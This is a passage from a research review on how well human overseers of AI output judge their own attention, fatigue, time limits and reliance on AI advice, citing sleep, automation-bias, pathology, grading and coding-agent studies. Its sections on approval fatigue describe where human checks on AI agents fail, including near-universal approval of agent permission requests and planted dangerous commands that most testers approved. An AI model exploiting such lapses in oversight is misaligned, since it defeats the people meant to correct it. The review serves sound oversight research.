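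Lapses of attention increased throughout the two weeks for people who slept six or four hours a night, and faster for those who slept four. But their feeling of sleepiness rose sharply at the start and then barely changed, and the difference in sleepiness between the two groups was not statistically significant. By the end, people on short nights performed as badly on some measures as people who had gone up to two nights without any sleep.

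soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* gives the size of the mismatch. After 14 short nights, people rated themselves about one point sleepier on the Stanford scale, which has seven points. After three nights without sleep, the increase was more than two points. Under total sleep loss the ratings rose almost in a straight line (a curvature of 0.86, where 1 is perfectly straight), whereas on short nights they flattened out (0.24).

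Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. Someone who sleeps for six hours is awake for 18, which is 2.16 hours over that limit and adds up to about 30 hours over 14 days. For someone who sleeps for four hours, the total is about 58. This relationship predicts nearly twice as many extra lapses in the four-hour group, yet the two groups' sleepiness ratings were hard to tell apart.

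The researchers concluded that people were "largely unaware" of their growing impairment. That is a reasonable reading, but participants were asked how sleepy they felt, not how many lapses they expected or thought they'd had. Their answers may have been correct. The brain-wave marker of the need for sleep also responded at the start and then hardly changed, so people may have judged their sleepiness well after it had stopped tracking their performance. They may also have adjusted their idea of normal, so that after ten short nights "fairly alert" meant fairly alert by the standards of that week.

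The experiment has other limits. With four conditions, each group was small, so a modest difference in sleepiness between the six-hour and four-hour groups could have gone undetected. The participants were young and did laboratory tests without colleagues, coffee or deadlines to keep them alert. The tests were also much simpler than checking a legal summary or a computer program.

Later experiments support parts of the pattern. In *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*, young men's sleepiness on the Karolinska scale rose from 3.22 at baseline to 3.82 after one short night and 4.66 after four, then barely changed, reaching 4.73 after seven. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, a group on five-hour nights accumulated attention lapses more than two and a half times as fast in the second week as in the first. A group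 on six and a half hours showed no such acceleration. Together, these results suggest that feeling sleepy is a better guide to impairment in the first few days than later, when impairment may be growing fastest.

The levelling-off may not be universal, however. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes several experiments in which sleepiness jumped after the first short night and then rose only modestly. But it also describes one by Lo and colleagues that found no clear jump after the first night and a strong accumulation of effects from the second.

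People also differ in how much lost sleep impairs them. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, found that this vulnerability behaves like a stable trait. Leproult and colleagues (2003), in *Individual differences in subjective and objective alertness in sleep deprivation are stable and unrelated*, found that differences in how alert people felt were unrelated to differences in their measured alertness. A manager who asks a team who is tired and sends those people home may therefore send home someone who can still do the work.

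Sleep loss and long periods of watching also make each other worse. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* compared people who built up a sleep debt over a working week with others who slept normally. On Friday, the two groups reacted equally fast in the first ten minutes of testing. By the last ten minutes, the people with a sleep debt had slowed and the others had not. A tired overseer who tests themselves on a few items at the start of a shift could therefore pass and still get worse an hour later.

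Sleepiness is therefore a useful warning, but a lack of it is poor evidence that someone is fit to check the AI's work, especially if they have slept badly for weeks and no longer find it unusual.

### Effort when working with AI

Checking AI output can take effort that people don't notice. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, asked 20 computer science students to read short pieces of Java code, half of them with a chatbot's help. Every few seconds, a small motor buzzed against each student's arm or shoulder, and the student pressed a button. People respond more slowly to the buzz when their main task takes more of their attention.

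Students responded 11.2% more slowly with the chatbot, enough to turn a 400-millisecond response into one of about 445. They were still 6.9% slower during the following quiz, without the chatbot. Typing doesn't explain the difference, because White and colleagues excluded periods when students were typing. Yet students rated their workload about the same with and without the chatbot.

The students seem not to have noticed the extra effort, but the researchers calculated that a sample of 20 people would reliably detect only fairly large differences, so the study could have missed a modest rise in felt workload. The students also gave their ratings after the quiz, so they had to remember the reading and the questions together. More importantly, the extra load didn't lower their quiz scores, which were high in both conditions. The experiment is therefore about mental load, and doesn't show that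 unnoticed load makes people miss faults.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied fatigue more directly in *When Help Hurts*, a paper presented at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, 60 people worked on three Python tasks, with and without AI. The same underlying model offered suggestions as they typed, answered questions in a chat or guided them through a structured form. AI help reduced their workload, saved time and made their code correct more often.

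Stress and fatigue nevertheless increased from task to task. To find out why, Fan and colleagues built an index of "verification load", the work of checking and repairing what the AI produces. They calculated it from failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, how much code people rewrote, their pauses, and how often they switched between activities. The index statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue.

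The result is plausible, but it doesn't prove that checking caused the fatigue. Fan and colleagues assigned the type of AI help but not the amount of checking, and tired programmers may also pause more and fail more often. Most participants were tested in a single session. The index measures how much effort people put into checking rather than how many faults they missed, so we can't tell whether those who felt more tired caught fewer faults.

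Outside the laboratory, many people say they find supervision tiring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents did both. beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article in which workers said AI tools had intensified their work. So people don't always underestimate how demanding AI work is. But these surveys didn't test how well anyone checks, and a developer who knows that reviewing is exhausting may still think they do it well.

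### The fiftieth request

Approval fatigue probably results largely from habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequences. Unlike tiredness, habituation is specific to what is repeated. A developer who has stopped reading permission requests may still read an email carefully a minute later, so they have little reason to suspect that their checking has weakened.

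People approve nearly all the requests that coding agents make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the share at 93%, and Anthropic later reported 97%. Most requests deserve approval, so these figures don't prove that nobody is paying attention.

Two hypothetical developers each review the same 1,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous. One reads them all and refuses the ten dangerous ones, along with 20 harmless ones she doesn't want. The other reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, which catches an average of 0.3 dangerous requests. Both approve 97%, so we can't tell them apart from their approval rates alone. We would also need to know which requests were dangerous.

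Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to single commands. That may be true, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design or have changed their mind, which are rarely reasons to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

Users who approve more may be supervising differently. An Anthropic study of Claude Code use found that experienced users let more sessions run without approving each action. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).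 Some of them have apparently stopped checking every step and started watching for problems. We can't tell from the interruption rate whether they catch more problems this way, because people also interrupt an agent to add something they forgot.

Planted commands are much better evidence, because everyone should refuse them. In Anthropic's test, refusals became rarer as sessions went on, which fits approval fatigue, but that decline is the smaller part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Unless they had brought a habit of approving requests from earlier work, repetition can't explain most of those failures, and a rested tester with few requests would still have been a weak safeguard.

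Of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Research on the bias blind spot would lead us to expect people to be aware of this, since a skipped check is easy to notice.

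The survey by Wu and colleagues did not test for two possible errors. It relied on self-reports, so developers who said they reviewed actions closely may not do so. Those who admitted to skimming may still believe they would notice a truly dangerous command. The second error would be more harmful because it makes skimming seem safe.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Users who choose this mode may have realised that they no longer read the permission requests, but they may equally have found the requests slow and annoying. Mitchell and colleagues quote developers who complain that being in the loop is "stultifying" and that they have to "babysit the outputs". These complaints show that people notice boredom. Mitchell and colleagues also cite older research on automation to argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities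 it requires, but they made no new measurements.

A fall in the time people spend on each request, while they go on approving as many, may be a better sign of approval fatigue than the approval rate. Even that is ambiguous, because people also get faster with practice or when they are in a hurry.

A decline in checking over several months can be too gradual to notice as it happens. One participant in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, with much more fact-checking. Others said they now spent more time checking. The first participant noticed the change, at least in hindsight, but couldn't tell from memory whether checking less was a mistake, since it might have been sensible if the tools had improved.

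People who stay busy can also fail to notice that they are paying less attention. In the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, some users described carrying on an active conversation with an AI without really thinking about what it said. Someone who has sent 20 messages in an hour is unlikely to feel disengaged.

### How much of this evidence compares feelings with performance?

Only some of these studies recorded both how people felt and how well they performed.

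| Source | What people rated | What researchers measured | How the two compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Dongen and colleagues, 14 short nights | Sleepiness | Lapses of attention | Both rose, then only lapses kept rising |
| Flynn-Evans and colleagues | Sleepiness | Lapses after the drive | Both rose without music, only sleepiness with it |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2007 | Sleepiness, inattention, monotony | Reaction times, brain activity | Both worsened until drivers felt better near the end |
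| White and colleagues | Workload | Reaction times | Only reaction times rose |

Krupinski's radiologists also belong in this group. Mackworth's clock test and Anthropic's planted commands measured only performance, and the survey by Wu and colleagues recorded only developers' self-reports. Fan and colleagues recorded fatigue and the work of checking, but not a catch rate.

We can't calculate a calibration gap even from the studies in the table, because lapses and sleepiness ratings are measured on different scales. We can only compare the direction and shape of the two curves. The sleep experiment is the most persuasive of the four on this comparison, because lapses kept increasing for days after the ratings had nearly levelled off. But its participants never rated their own performance, and someone who felt only slightly sleepy might still have expected to perform badly.

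## What does time pressure do, and do people allow for it?

Even a rested and attentive overseer can have too little time. Imagine a six-hour shift with 120 AI outputs to review, which leaves three minutes for each. If a real check takes eight minutes, the overseer can check only 45 of them. If the faults are evenly spread and only a real check reveals them, the overseer will catch about 37.5% at most, however attentive they are. In general:

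highest catch rate = time available ÷ (number of outputs × time per real check)

which here is 360 ÷ (120 × 8) = 0.375.

The overseer could beat this limit if they guessed correctly which outputs are risky, or if a quick look exposed some faults. Giving every output three minutes would miss every fault that takes eight minutes to find, though it may seem more thorough. Overseers who watch themselves for tiredness or carelessness won't notice this problem, because it comes from the workload.

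Time pressure may also change how much people rely on the AI while they check.

### Ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells, a figure laboratories need before running genetic tests. The experts judged 20 images without AI, and two weeks later judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images came with a ten-second timer. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half the images and much less accurate on the rest.

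Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. Because the 560 include cases where the AI was right, experts followed more than 7% of the advice that could have misled them. In another 29, experts corrected their mistakes by following the AI. These changes did slightly more harm than good, although the AI cut the experts' average error from 14.4 percentage points to 12.0.

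Participants made 19 harmful changes with the timer and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the timer and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure seems to make automation bias more severe. They did not test this difference statistically, and the errors varied so much that chance could easily explain it.

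The AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Pathologists often disagree about these percentages, and one who estimates 23% might estimate 27% two weeks later without any advice. The experts never repeated the task without the AI, so we don't know how many estimates would have crossed the 25% line anyway.

### How far the AI's number pulled the estimates

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring on the AI's number by comparing each expert's final estimate with the AI's estimate and with the one the expert had made alone:

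reliance = |final − own| ÷ (|final − own| + |final − AI's|)

For example, an expert might estimate 20% alone, see the AI's estimate of 40% and settle on 30%. Their reliance would be 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. It would be 0 if they stayed at 20% and 1 if they adopted the AI's 40%.

Average reliance on the AI was 0.48 without the timer and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise. A regression analysis also found that the AI had more influence with the timer. The weight of its estimates in the experts' final answers was 0.41 without the timer and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the experts' own estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

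Giving the AI half the weight may be reasonable, since combining estimates usually helps. It is more worrying that experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was worse than their own, although they moved less.

The reliance formula also counts movement away from the AI's estimate as reliance. If the same expert had moved from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, their reliance would be 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. Ordinary variation between the two rounds can therefore look like reliance. The timer made the experts' unaided estimates less accurate and may also have made them more variable, which could explain part of the rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. Greater variability would also tend to reduce the weight these estimates get in the regression.

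### When pressure increases reliance

Many researchers expect people to rely more on AI when they are short of time. *Offloading Score* (2026) tests a new measure of reliance by checking whether it is higher for people who have one hour to build a web application than for those who have four. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, an experiment with a simulated drone, found that people under pressure were more likely to depend on an automated aid for spotting targets. But other experiments suggest that the effect depends on when people see the advice and which part of the work they have to rush.

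In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules to their symptoms. Some saw the AI's advice before answering, while others answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

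In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. One timer showed a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could go over it. The scores below give half credit for a second-best medicine, and "bad advice" includes second-best advice.

| | Score without timers | Score with timers | Bad advice followed without timers | Bad advice followed with timers |
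|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Advice before answering | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after answering | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the advice first, the timers raised the share of bad advice they followed by 18 percentage points but lowered their scores by only 3. They also took 41 seconds per puzzle instead of 76. They had become much worse at catching bad advice, which is an overseer's job, but they could reasonably feel that they were coping well because they were faster and their scores had hardly changed.

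The first experiment, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, had less clear results. When the advice came first, they followed 56% of the bad advice with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with timers also stayed fast after the timers disappeared. Practice may explain some of that speed, but people may also keep hurrying after the time pressure ends.

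Time pressure can reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Cutting the time for the first decision did not consistently increase reliance, and cutting the time for revision usually reduced it. A likely explanation is that people in a hurry do whatever takes least effort, which is to accept the AI's answer if they see it first but to keep their own if they have already decided.

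People may change their first answer if time pressure has made them doubt it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then answered again without another look at the faces. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

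People changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. The system was far more accurate than they were, so changing was mostly sensible. Their final answers were right 77.6% of the time after two seconds and 79.8% after ten, and they would have done better by always accepting the system's answer.

Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in how often people accepted the system's mistakes under time pressure. When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44% after a two-second look and 31% after a ten-second one, but each person saw only two wrong verdicts at each speed, too few to rule out a real effect. They also found no significant effects in an earlier version of the experiment, which used an easier set of faces.

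More time doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at resisting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. But participants chose how long to take, so the extra time may not have caused either difference.

Time pressure may do the most harm through errors that nobody notices at the time. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure. The share of forbidden items that people missed rose by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4.0. At a real checkpoint, staff discover a false alarm when they open the bag, but they may never learn about a missed item.

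### Do people feel less sure when they are rushed?

The pathology experts' confidence hardly changed under time pressure. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, reports an average of 3.65 out of 5 without the timer and 3.63 with it. With the AI's help, their average error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2 points, so their steady confidence is weak evidence that they failed to allow for the pressure. Their confidence was a reasonable guide to their accuracy, but it did not reflect their growing reliance on the AI.

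The face-matching results are slightly stronger evidence that people don't allow for time pressure. Before seeing the system's verdict, participants were right about 68% of the time after a ten-second look and 63% after a two-second one. Yet Hua and colleagues found that participants' confidence was broadly similar at all three viewing times.

People sometimes notice the effect of a deadline. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, 109 clinicians and final-year medical students answered 16 clinical questions from memory and then again with a search system. Searching improved the rate of correct answers by 32% under low time pressure but only 6% under high pressure. Participants under high pressure also reported lower confidence and more stress.

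The contrast may arise because the search system was not an AI that suggested answers. People who run out of time while searching know that they haven't finished. People given an AI's verdict have a complete answer even if they have had little time to check it, so they may not feel that they have more to do.

Confidence after a task also differs from a forecast made before it. Swaroop and colleagues asked participants before their experiments how well they perform under time pressure. Among those who then worked with timers, people who rated themselves higher tended to follow more bad advice. This would fit with some people overrating their ability to cope, but it is very weak evidence, because the reported correlation of 0.35 doesn't match the reported p-value of 0.051 for a sample of that size, and the questions were about performance in general.

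No published study appears to have asked overseers to predict how many more errors they would miss under time pressure and then measured how many more they did miss. We therefore don't know whether they typically underestimate the effect, overestimate it or judge it about right. In the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people admitted to rushing when they were busy, but they did not estimate how many errors they missed as a result.

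### How long people think AI work takes

We have better evidence on the related question of whether people can judge how long a task takes with AI. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, people expected a chatbot to save far more time than it did on simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or finding a spelling mistake. On the easier versions, people with the chatbot took about 70 seconds, 10 seconds longer than people without it.

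Across all the tasks, writing the prompts took an average of 48.7 seconds, and reading and using the replies took another 37.6 seconds. People's average forecast for a whole task with the chatbot was shorter than the time spent writing prompts alone, so it left no time to read or check the replies.

People did not seem to learn from experience. In a further experiment, people who had just done two tasks with the chatbot chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. The chatbot group was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. All the tasks took less than five minutes, so typing a prompt was a large part of the work, and people may judge longer tasks better.

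METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested longer tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks from their own software projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

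This trial had only 16 developers, and the slowdown is less certain than the developers' misjudgement of it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the data with a method for small samples and found that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 0.2% saving to a 41.6% slowdown. Even a 0.2% saving is almost 20 percentage points less than the developers thought they had saved. They had also just done the work, so they could draw on recent experience, unlike the people who made forecasts for Yu and colleagues.

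The slowdown has probably ended. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both results were compatible with a slowdown. METR believes the real savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

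Developers may also find it harder to keep track of time with newer tools. Some told METR that they had trouble reporting how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Overseers who switch between tasks this way could misjudge how much time each check needs.

People still report large gains. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, carried out between February and April, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. METR's staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may also have overcorrected or done different work. The survey didn't measure anyone's speed, and tools had improved a great deal since the trial, so it can't show how much people were exaggerating.

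### Accepting too much work

None of these studies measured how long people think it takes to check an AI's output. But if overseers underestimate checking time in the same way, they may agree to check more than they can check properly.

The overseer with 120 outputs might believe that a real check takes four minutes. They would then expect to check 90 outputs, or 75% of them, in six hours, and might accept the shift as demanding but manageable. If each check takes eight minutes instead, they will have finished only 22 after about three hours. Unless they leave some unchecked or ask for more time, they will have less than two minutes for each of the other 98, when they may also be more tired.

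This overseer may be right about their own attention and their resistance to automation bias. Suppose they correctly estimate that they catch 90% of faults when they check properly. They would expect to catch 90% of the faults in 75% of the outputs, or about 68% of all faults. With time for only 45 proper checks, they would catch about 34%. The calibration gap is 34 percentage points, all of it from misjudging how long a check takes.

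## Do expertise, self-confidence, training or warnings protect an overseer?

Overseers can miss faults even when they have enough time, so an employer might appoint experts or people who trust their own judgement, let recruits practise on a system that fails, or warn them that the AI makes mistakes. These measures might improve overseers' checking, their knowledge of how well they check, or both. Suppose a course raises the share of faults an overseer catches from 50% to 60%, but raises their estimate of that share from 60% to 80%. They now check better, but their calibration gap has grown from 10 points to 20.

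### Expertise

Experts also follow machines too readily. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments with automated aids and found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They found that experts were also prone to complacency, which is monitoring a machine too little, typically while busy with other tasks. Simple practice did not eliminate it.

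Parasuraman and Manzey traced both failures largely to attention, which would explain why expertise gives limited protection. An expert knows what a fault looks like but can recognise one only when their attention is on the right place.

Expertise may even make people's accounts of their own checking less reliable. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator whose automation sometimes missed a problem or raised a false alert. When explaining their decisions afterwards, the pilots often remembered seeing signs that would have confirmed the alert, although none had appeared. They knew what usually accompanies a real fault, and may have filled in their memories from that knowledge. A novice couldn't do this as easily, so an expert's mistaken report may be more detailed and convincing.

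Skill at the task seems to help people resist wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists of varying experience assess mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's assessments. Wrong suggestions made every group much less accurate, but accuracy fell the least among the most experienced radiologists. The groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so the experienced radiologists were better mainly at resisting wrong ones.

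But experts can also reject advice that would have helped them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although the two often overlap.

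Suppose a radiologist thinks disease is as likely as not until a shadow on the image favours it by 4 to 1, and the AI's output then also favours it by 4 to 1. If the AI had separate evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If it was responding to the same shadow, the odds would still be 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist whose only mistake was to count the same evidence twice would be too confident whenever the AI agreed with them.

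There is less evidence that experience with AI helps than that skill at the task does. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, more skilled programmers resolved more silent defects, but experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. Evolution AI, a software company, describes on its blog a radiology study in which neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted whom the AI would help or harm. That result is compatible with the mammogram experiment, because an experienced radiologist who resists wrong advice but also ignores good advice may gain no more from an AI than a beginner who accepts both.

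### Confidence in one's own judgement

People are less likely to give up an answer they feel sure of. In Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 121 people read short summaries of company conference calls and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their own. When the two disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer 23% of the time if they had been fairly confident and 42% of the time if they had not.

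The researchers also randomly told participants that the AI was either 51% accurate, which is barely better than chance, or 80% accurate. Confident people switched 16% of the time when told the lower figure and 30% when told the higher one. Unsure people switched almost equally often in the two cases, 40% and 45% of the time.

But resisting advice is useful only when the advice is wrong. Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that perfect control over people's confidence could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. This would mean raising people's confidence when the AI was wrong and lowering it when the AI was right. Doing that reliably would require already knowing which answers were wrong, in which case there would be little need for an overseer.

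People who overrate their own performance may reject a lot of good advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people difficult multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six. After the first set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers grouped them by whether the estimate was too low, correct or too high.

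| | Estimate too low | Estimate correct | Estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores switched answers less often and missed most of the corrections the AI offered. They showed no sign of resisting wrong advice better. But the figures in the last row are unreliable, because each person received only two wrong answers from the AI and many would not have started with the right answer to either question.

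He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's performance leads to underreliance, but this is hard to establish because they grouped participants by comparing expected scores with final scores, which depended partly on how participants used the advice. Suppose two participants each get two questions right alone and expect to finish with four. One accepts three good corrections and finishes with five, so she is counted as underestimating herself. The other rejects them all and finishes with two, so he is counted as overestimating himself. Rejecting good advice can therefore put people in the overestimating group, even if their self-estimates had no influence on how they used it.

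A better test would measure people's opinion of their skill beforehand, on separate questions. An experiment by Schaffer and colleagues, as described by He and colleagues, came closer to this. Participants played a game in which they could consult an intelligent assistant. Those who considered themselves very familiar with the task said they trusted the assistant more but relied on it less. In research by Logg and colleagues, which He and colleagues also cite, experts discounted an algorithm's advice more than laypeople did.

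### Correcting people's opinion of themselves

If people rely on AI badly because they misjudge their own skill, showing them how well they really do should help. A study by He and colleagues tested this by having all participants answer four extra questions between the two main sets. Half of them then saw the right answers, with an explanation of why any wrong choice was wrong. The other half got no feedback.

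Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then received feedback, the average error in their self-estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Those who had overestimated themselves went from 46% of answers right to 51%, a change that could be due to chance. Those who had underestimated themselves dropped from 73% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the underestimators learned they were better than they had thought and then felt superior to the AI.

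Luck could produce the same pattern. Someone with the average 57% chance of getting each question right would typically score about 1.2 questions above or below their expected total on a set of six. People who scored higher than they had estimated had often been lucky, and people who scored lower had often been unlucky. That luck usually wouldn't carry over to the next set, so the first group would tend to do worse and the second group better, with or without feedback. Their self-estimates would also tend to look more accurate the second time.

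He and colleagues assigned the feedback at random, so comparing everyone who received it with everyone who did not avoids this problem. They found no significant difference between the two groups in accuracy or reliance on the AI on the second set of questions. People may have learned something about themselves from the feedback, but it did not clearly make them better at using the AI.

### Teachers who marked after a machine

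Being at ease with technology is another kind of self-confidence, and it may make people defer more to AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They attributed the mark at random to a colleague or to an AI. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved 2.

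The teachers then gave their own marks. When the suggested mark was too harsh, their marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the average gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

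The teachers relied too much on the AI's harsh marks, but most of the problem had nothing to do with AI. Every suggested mark was three points too harsh or too generous. Even when the suggestion came from a colleague, the teachers left nearly half of a harsh error and almost two-thirds of a generous one uncorrected, although they had a list of the right answers. Some may have disagreed that marks should depend only on the number of right answers, since several wrote that they also consider things like illness and family circumstances when they grade.

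The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49 points) and no detectable effect on the others. It also clearly affected teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, and those who taught humanities. The differences between groups are uncertain because the ranges of plausible effects overlap. Years of teaching experience made no detectable difference. If the result for technological literacy holds up, an employer who chose tech-savvy teachers to oversee an AI grader could end up with the more deferential ones.

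Goulas and colleagues think that teachers accepted the harsh marks mainly because they saw the AI as competent. This explanation is doubtful, because they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, for both harsh and generous marks. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, so some may have been justifying those marks.

On average, the teachers were also slightly unwilling to let an AI grade at all (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5). A teacher with that opinion might expect to be especially strict with an AI's marks. The researchers did not ask teachers how much the suggested mark had influenced them, so we can't tell whether they were aware of its influence.

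### Practice, instruction and accountability

People check an automated system more carefully after seeing it fail. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises several experiments in which operators of a simulated industrial process encountered system errors during training and relied on the system less afterwards.

Bahner and colleagues (2008) ran one of these experiments, in which an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that this could happen. The first group later checked more of the information needed to confirm a diagnosis, but still not all of it. Few people in either group then followed a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment could not show whether the training also reduced commission errors.

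Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested training in a simulated flight task. Participants who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors (following a wrong instruction from the machine), but no fewer omission errors (missing a problem the machine failed to report). A likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check and can remind them of their training, whereas nothing appears on the screen when the machine misses a problem. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error.

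Accountability has had mixed results. In another flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues made some of their professional pilots accountable, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with, so making other pilots feel accountable might not lead them to check more.

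Kupfer and colleagues also told people that they were responsible for their decisions, but this did not make them check more. People already know they are responsible for their work, so a reminder may add little unless they also expect someone to examine that work.

General lessons about AI can be less effective than practice. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance. Secondary-school students solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT. Those who had the lesson accepted about as many wrong suggestions as the others but ignored more of the right ones.

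Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Some kinds of preparation clearly reduced particular failures in the experiments by Bahner, Skitka and their colleagues, but those results are consistent with the conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". The experiments recorded errors and checking, not what trainees believed about themselves. A trainee who has learned to question the machine's wrong instructions could reasonably feel less prone to automation bias, without realising that they still miss just as many problems when the machine raises no alarm.

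### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

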